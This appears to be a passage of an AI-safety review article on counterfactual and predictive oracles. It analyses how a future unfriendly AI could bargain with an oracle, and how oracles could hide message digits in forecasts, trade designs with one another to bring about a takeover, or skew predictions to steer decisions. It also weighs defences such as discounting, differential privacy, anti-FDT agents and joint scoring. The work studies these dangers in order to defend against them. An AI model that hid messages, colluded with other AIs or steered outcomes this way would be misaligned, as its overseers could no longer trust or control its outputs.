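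Armstrong also combines the guard with discounting. The oracle makes predictions about the whole coming year. After an erasure, it earns rewards for accuracy throughout the year, with early rewards counting for much more. The rewards become final only at the end of the year, and a shutdown cancels them all. If each day counts for 0.9 times as much as the day before, only 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, of the total remains after day 30. A UFAI that takes over at that point can offer the oracle at most that 4%, while a shutdown would cancel the 96% it has already earned. Armstrong concludes that even a small risk of shutdown would not be worth taking.

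This reasoning has a gap, because nobody reads the answer in the erasure world. A dangerous message there cannot alarm people, so including one does not change the risk that they will shut the oracle down. Making the whole reward cancellable could even help the UFAI. Once it controls the guard, it can cancel the entire year's reward if the message is missing, which gives it control over 100% of the reward instead of 4%. The designers could avoid this by making each day's reward final immediately.

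The oracle would then have to weigh the accuracy it loses by including a message against the late reward a UFAI could offer. In the earlier example, hiding a message in the last three digits of a profit forecast increased the oracle's expected reward if the chance of a UFAI was above about four in a million. If the oracle hides message digits in all of its daily forecasts and the UFAI controls only 4% of the reward, the threshold rises to about one in 10,000. But the oracle can avoid losing any early accuracy by hiding the message only in its forecasts for the days after day 30, which lowers the threshold back to about four in a million.

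Alice could read only the first 30 days of forecasts, but that amounts to using an oracle with a 30-day horizon. Discounting is also weak against a UFAI that arrives soon, since 48% of the reward remains after the first week, and it gives an honest oracle no reason to leave out a UFAI's text.

### Limiting what people learn

One entry in *Contest* is meant to limit the influence of UFAIs, on the assumption that they will write some of the predicted messages. As in cousin_it's scheme, the oracle predicts what people would write to their past selves after an erasure. But here it gives a probability for every possible message, and Alice reads none of them. Instead, she asks a computer a question about them, and the computer adds random noise to its reply.

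The method comes from differential privacy, a theory of how to answer questions about a database without revealing much about any individual in it. Because of the noise, changing one record has little effect on the probability of any reply. In the contest entry, the computer samples 100 messages, ten of them written by UFAIs. If changing one message alters the probability of each reply by at most 1%, changing all ten alters it by a factor of at most 1.01¹⁰, or about 1.105. Allowing a factor of two would give the UFAIs one bit of influence.

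The entry suggests, as an example, counting how many messages sound panicked. With the standard kind of noise, limiting ten UFAI messages to one bit in total requires a standard deviation of about 20 in a count out of 100. Sampling more messages does not shrink the noise relative to the sample, because the number of UFAI messages grows too. If UFAIs wrote only 1% of the sample, the standard deviation would fall to about two in 100.

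Wei Dai objected that the constraint seemed to rule out many desirable uses of counterfactual oracles, including all of Wei Dai's own entries. Counting panicked messages also did not seem very useful to Wei Dai. The entry's author agreed that the noise would completely scramble a list of messages for a person to read. The method suits questions where an error does limited harm, such as finding a trading strategy that makes money even if some of the predicted share prices are fake. But the author also saw that the method would reward recklessness, because whoever assumed the lowest probability of a UFAI would win the market.

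A later comment on Armstrong's analysis applies the idea to a single question. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a UFAI arises within a month, and people want to know whether a line of research will pay off in that time. They ask only whether the oracle gives "yes" a probability above 20%. Let y be the probability of "yes" if there is no UFAI, and u the probability if there is one. The oracle's figure is

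0.99y + 0.01u

Since u ranges from 0 to 1, a figure above 20% means y is above about 19.2%, and a figure of 20% or less means y is at most about 20.2%. The comment gives slightly looser bounds of 19% and 21%. The UFAI can change the reply only if y lies in the narrow range between the bounds, and even then it gains only one bit.

According to the comment, one bit could at most double the chance of a UFAI for the next question. This guarantee weakens over a long series of questions, because seven doublings would take a 1% chance past 100%. That is a worst case, in which the true probability falls in the narrow range every time.

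Both versions assume that the oracle reports its probabilities honestly. An oracle that has accepted a UFAI's bargain could distort all 100 messages instead of ten, and the noise would no longer be enough. A yes-or-no reply still limits the oracle to one bit.

### Searching the predicted world

Another commenter imagined an oracle that simulates the world in complete physical detail, with a program that looks for a UFAI in the simulation and returns an error if it finds one. If molecular nanotechnology were the only thing that could break through Alice's defences, the program could look for that, but it would also return an error if humans developed nanotechnology. Alternatively, it could look for any process trying to influence the oracle's output, except those that run on neurons, so that people could still write messages. But a UFAI might then build a copy of itself out of neurons. The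 idea would also be hard to apply to a neural network that predicts text, because it has no such simulation to search.

### Comparing the defences

The middle columns of the table cover a single step back from a UFAI that arises within one oracle's horizon.

| Defence | Honest oracle reports the UFAI's text | Oracle bargains with the UFAI | Bucket chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent future UFAIs | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
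| Horizons of minutes | Makes it very unlikely | Makes it very unlikely | Requires a huge number of links |
| Joint erasure | No protection | No protection | Stops it if no oracle is left out |
| A date no horizon covers | No protection | No protection | Stops it at that date |
| Pause after erasure | No protection | No protection | Stops it if everyone pauses |
| Forward-looking AIs | Little protection | Removes most of the motive | Removes the motive for bargains |
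| Guard and shutdown | Removes takeovers it catches | Removes takeovers it catches | Weakens each link |
| Discounting | No protection | Little protection | Little protection |
| Differential privacy | Limits the UFAI's influence | Works only if replies are very short | Weakens each link |
| Search for a UFAI | Works if the search succeeds | Works if the search succeeds | Works if the search succeeds |

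## Later work: oracles that bargain and language models that predict

Armstrong originally argued that the bucket chain could hasten a UFAI but not create one. A commenter then asked whether two oracles running at the same time, with independent erasures, could cooperate to bring about a UFAI that would reward them both. Armstrong agreed that they could and corrected his analysis. He wrote that he had always known this in the back of his mind and that cousin_it had recently reminded him of it.

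### A trade between two oracles

In this trade, each of two oracles, O1 and O2, includes in its answer the design of an AI that would reward the other. O1 earns a reward only when its own answer is erased. If each answer has a 1% chance of erasure, people can still read O2's answer in 99 of every 100 such cases. If they build the AI that O2 designed, it can take over and give O1 the maximum reward, or make O1's forecast come true.

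O1's side of the trade costs it very little. Its own design takes effect only when people read it, and in that case O1 earns nothing anyway. The design may make O1's forecast slightly less accurate, but this matters only when both answers stay hidden and no UFAI appears. If a is what O1 gains from the UFAI and b is what it loses in accuracy, the trade is worthwhile when

0.99·a > 0.01·b

Suppose an honest forecast scores 90 on average and adding a design lowers that by one point. The UFAI gives 100 to an oracle that included a design and 0 to one that did not. If an erasure hides O1's answer, its expected score is as follows.

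| | O2 is honest | O2 includes a design |
|---|---|---|
| O1 is honest | 90 | 0.9 |
| O1 includes a design | 89 | 99.89 |

Two CDT oracles that expect honesty from each other will stay honest, because honesty is worth 90 to each and including a design is worth 89. Two oracles that follow functional decision theory (FDT) and know that they reason alike will treat their choices as linked. Both will include a design, because that is worth 99.89 to each, compared with 90 if both stay honest. Low-bandwidth oracles could also pool their answers to convey a design, although a one-megabyte program would take two million four-bit answers.

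Building only one oracle does not rule out the trade unless the oracle is sure it is the only one. Otherwise it could design a UFAI that searches for other oracles and rewards those that would have done the same. One commenter worried that even an oracle asked about tomorrow's weather might try this, and that oracles with little knowledge of their surroundings would be the most likely to. The reply was that the message has to produce a UFAI before the other oracle's horizon ends. That is unlikely at first, and the likelihood depends on how many digits the forecast contains.

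### How an FDT oracle recruits a CDT oracle

Alice might make her own oracle follow CDT, but she cannot control how other people build theirs. Suppose that O1 follows CDT, O2 follows FDT, and each knows the other's code. O2 commits to including a design. O1 reads this in O2's code and treats it as fixed, so it considers only the right-hand column of the table. It compares 0.9 with 99.89 and includes a design too. O2 does not have to commit first if O1 can predict that O2 will include the design whatever O1 does, and O2 has a strong incentive to be predictable.

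Game theorists study a similar situation, which they call program games. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Oesterheld explains that letting players submit programs changes little if each program simply cooperates or defects, and that the important addition is giving the programs access to each other. Keeping an oracle's code secret might therefore help, but only if other oracles cannot work out its behaviour another way.

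### Armstrong's anti-FDT agent

Switching O1 to FDT would not help, because both oracles would then be willing to trade. Armstrong instead proposed an "anti-FDT" agent (AFDT) that combines the two theories. The agent has a default answer, such as a blank page, and decides in two steps.

1. It reasons like an FDT agent that is certain to give the default answer. Wherever its algorithm runs, or another agent predicts it, it assumes a blank page and works out how everyone else would respond.
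2. It holds those responses fixed and chooses the answer with the best causal effects, as though this choice had no bearing on the first step.

If O1 is an AFDT agent, it first works out what O2 would do if O1 gave a blank page. A blank page contains no design for an AI that would reward O2, so O2 does best by being honest. O1 then compares 90 with 89 and is also honest.

O2 could try to avoid this by pretending that it will include a design no matter what. If O1 believes this, the second step leads O1 to join in. O1 therefore has to recognise the bluff, because if O1 really gave a blank page, O2 would lose a point and gain nothing by including the design. If some earlier agent built O2 to be incapable of honesty, O1 has to apply the first step to that agent's choice. An FDT agent also has to watch for such tricks, and it must distinguish extortion, which it should refuse, from trade, which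 it should accept. An AFDT agent ignores both extortion and trade.

The same reasoning should lead an AFDT oracle to ignore an offer from a future UFAI, which gains nothing by rewarding an oracle that would give Alice a blank page. This reasoning does not stop an honest oracle from reporting text that a UFAI has written.

Armstrong listed which combinations of oracles seemed safe from trades with one another.

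| Combination | Armstrong's verdict |
|---|---|
| Oracles that fall outside one another's episodes | Seems safe |
| Counterfactual oracles, all CDT | Seems safe |
| Counterfactual oracles, all but one AFDT | Seems safe |
| Counterfactual oracles, some AFDT and some CDT | Seems safe |
| Low-bandwidth oracles in any of the last three mixtures, answering simultaneously and in isolation | Seems safe |
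| FDT oracles, alone or with CDT oracles | Could be dangerous |
| Low-bandwidth oracles answering one after another | Could be dangerous |

The case in the last row is dangerous even under CDT. A low-bandwidth oracle earns its reward in the world where people read its answer, so the first oracle can provide part of a UFAI's design and leave the next to continue it, if the finished UFAI will reward them both. A counterfactual oracle has no such motive, because this UFAI would arise only in a world that doesn't count toward its reward.

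Armstrong warned that AFDT acts on a false picture of the world, since O2 may respond to what O1 actually writes rather than to the blank page. He also noted that it takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defects against its own copy in a prisoner's dilemma. An AFDT agent would therefore try to design a successor that does not use AFDT, and its builders would have to make sure that training or self-modification did not remove it.

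### Which box the oracle is in

As in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that does not know which copy it is can behave much like an FDT agent, and AFDT has the same weakness. Armstrong thought designers could solve this by telling the oracle that it is the one in this box, answering this question at this time, and that it should behave as if this were true even if it is not.

A commenter called Ofer asked how anyone could do this with a trained model. A distant superintelligence could simulate the oracle's surroundings and generate the same inputs and training data, so the data would not single out the box that Armstrong had in mind. The reply was to describe both kinds of world to the oracle and have it assign zero probability to the simulated kind. This would work against most superintelligences, but not one that could simulate the whole reachable universe.

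Ofer answered that this assumes the designers can choose the model's prior before they build it. If they instead train a large model to answer questions, an instruction about the prior is just more input, and the simulations can include the same instruction. The objection seems right about instructions, but the exchange leaves open whether a trained model would give any weight to such simulations.

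Ofer raised a related problem under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. An oracle that cares only about its current score might try to bring about many copies of itself that are certain to score perfectly, so that it is more likely to be one of them. Christiano replied that training would penalise this behaviour if it appeared during training, so the danger is that the model learns a goal its designers did not intend.

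### Accurate forecasts that support each other

Another commenter described how two oracles could bring about a UFAI without bargaining. Each oracle simulates a world without itself, one to predict share prices and the other to predict crop yields. Suppose both forecasts happen to encode the same UFAI. If an erasure hides the crop forecast, people read the share price forecast and build the UFAI, which then controls farming so that the harvest encodes its own program. This makes the crop forecast accurate. If the erasure hides the share price forecast instead, people build the UFAI from the crop forecast, and it makes the share prices match their forecast. CDT doesn't prevent this, because neither oracle chooses its answer to earn a reward.

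The example proves that such a pair of forecasts would be self-consistent, but not that oracles would produce it. A pair of ordinary forecasts can also be self-consistent, and which pair the oracles produce depends on how they resolve the circle of predictions.

A simpler version of the problem involves no UFAI. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle ignores the effect of its own answer but includes the effect of the other's, so the two forecasts move toward a self-confirming value. In the earlier example of a company whose profit is 6 if nobody reads a forecast, two oracles, each with an independent 1% chance of erasure, would settle on about 10.39, close to the self-confirming value of 10.5. If a single random draw decided both erasures, each oracle would answer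 6.

An oracle trained to predict a world in which it does not exist has a similar problem, because people in that world may build a replacement and ask it the same question. Rubi and Johannes concluded that the oracle would have to predict a world in which nobody can build oracles, and that nobody knew how to train it to do so.

### Asking a language model for a post from 2050

Language models made the older worry about honest prediction more practical. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of the text that its data collection would pick up, and a prompt as a condition on that prediction. Given a prompt for an Alignment Forum post from 2050, a good enough model has to infer how the world might develop until then and write a likely post. Wei Dai had proposed much the same request in a contest entry. The danger is the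 one Leong noticed, except that a malign AI in 2050 may be writing for people who read the prediction decades earlier.

Unlike Armstrong's bargain, this doesn't require the UFAI to reward the model. The model has finished training before anyone asks the question, so there is no score for a UFAI to seize.

Asking for better work increases the danger. Suppose a model assigns a 1 in 10,000 chance to people solving the alignment problem within a year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance to there being a malign AI that would fake a solution. If the prompt includes a statement that a full solution has appeared, the model should treat the malign AI as ten times as likely as people to have written it. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to a brilliant game of chess, which was probably played by people in 1990 but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. A model can also be dangerous without being superintelligent.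 They point out that nobody should trust even a human researcher who was trying hard to write what a malign superintelligence would write.

### The future or a different present

A model might not predict the future at all, because its training data contain only text from the past. It could treat a post dated 2050 as something a person wrote today and dated falsely. Hubinger and colleagues tested this informally on GPT-3.5, a family of OpenAI models now several generations old. One of the models often judged a newspaper excerpt to be fake when it was dated after 2022, even if it accepted the same excerpt with an earlier date. The results were erratic. The model might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when the date was changed to 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues tentatively concluded that the model regarded text about the future as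 fiction.

Another test gave the model the heading "The future of AI". It wrote a bland article that ended by saying an AI writer had written it. This could mean that the model was already predicting AI authors, but its fine-tuning may have taught it to describe itself as an AI. Neither test is much evidence about more recent models.

Developers could encourage real forecasts by training a model on texts in order of date, or by labelling every text with its date and web address. It is less clear whether they should. Forecast texts may come from a future with many powerful AIs. If the model is instead asked for text from a different present, a full solution to alignment appearing today would be so surprising that the model might explain it by a malign AI that already exists. Hubinger and colleagues did not favour either option overall.

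### Choosing safer conditions

Their main remedy is to choose conditions under which people rather than AIs probably wrote the text. A prompt could describe a world where a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, or one where safety researchers survive a nuclear war and continue their work while AI development has stopped. This remedy is limited because a malign AI that already exists could fake the evidence of the disaster. With the same 1 in 1,000 chance of such an AI, if the model assigns the disaster a probability of 1 in 100, there is still about a 9% chance that the AI wrote the text.

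Training only on older data would lower that chance but would leave out useful information. Developers could also remove AI-written text from the training data, hoping the model learns never to predict it, but a malign AI could persuade people to write what it wanted. They could instead split the research into many short, separate predictions. But if each has an independent 1% chance of containing a malign AI's text, people should expect about one in every 100 to contain it. They also cannot feed one prediction into the next to gain more time, as in cousin_it's original scheme, because a year of research appearing overnight is itself suspicious.

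Hubinger and colleagues also considered prompting the model to act as a counterfactual oracle, by asking it about a world in which people ignored its output because of a random number generator's result. However, a prompt can supply only the observation that the generator gave this result, and the model might suspect that a malign AI had tampered with it. Other predictors could also exist in that world and publish forecasts that depend on what this model would have written. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that the predicted world should probably contain no powerful AIs, which is close to what Rubi and Johannes had recommended.

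Conditioning does not help with Ofer's problem, because a simulation can contain any observation that a prompt describes. Hubinger and colleagues hoped for a model that predicts one specific physical process of data collection rather than every process that could have produced the same data. Training might produce such a model because representing simulations does not improve performance in training. A very general method of prediction would include simulations anyway, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that telling the two kinds of model apart would probably require looking inside the model.

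### Predictors with no stake in the outcome

More recent research aims to build predictors that are safe without such careful prompts. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed Scientist AI, a system that has no freedom in choosing its output because it must give its best estimate of a conditional probability. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) developed a more formal safety argument for it in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They address the risk that a predictor acquires its own goals, not the risk of a message from a future UFAI, but the design affects both.

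The predictor trains on a fixed set of data, and nothing in its training rewards it for the effects of its answers. A future UFAI therefore cannot influence it by offering a better score. The training data also separate facts from claims. They record a forum post as a claim made by a certain author on a certain date, and users can then ask how likely the claim is to be true. Alice would receive a probability instead of the UFAI's prose. But she could still ask what a future post will say, and an accurate answer would bring back the original danger. A guardrail estimates how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase is too large. The guardrail would have to recognise the harm in a text whose author may be much more capable than the guardrail itself.

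Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability of training a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share that dangerous predictors make up of any group with similar training loss, before training favours any of them, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. They argue that both should be small, but the theorem does not give their values. It also covers only a single predictor, so it does not rule out trades between oracles or forecasts that support each other. Bengio and colleagues leave interactions between predictors to future work.

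*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) analyses several predictors at once. In one example, a patient has a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. A hospital asks a predictor for the risk under each option and then chooses. The predictor is scored only on the option the hospital takes, and a 90% risk is easier to forecast than a 20% risk. With squared error, the expected loss is 0.09 without care and 0.16 with it, so the predictor scores better if it makes care look useless.

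Hudson's solution is to have two predictors compete, each receiving its own accuracy score minus the other's. If both are honest, each expects a net score of zero whichever option the hospital takes, so neither gains by steering the decision. Hudson proves that the hospital can then identify the option it prefers. In small experiments, this kind of training also removed manipulation that models had already learned.

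The rule would also discourage trades between the two competitors, because their scores always add up to zero. If a UFAI made both forecasts perfect, each competitor would score zero. The UFAI could still tempt one competitor by making its forecast right and the other's wrong, and either competitor could trade with an oracle outside the competition.
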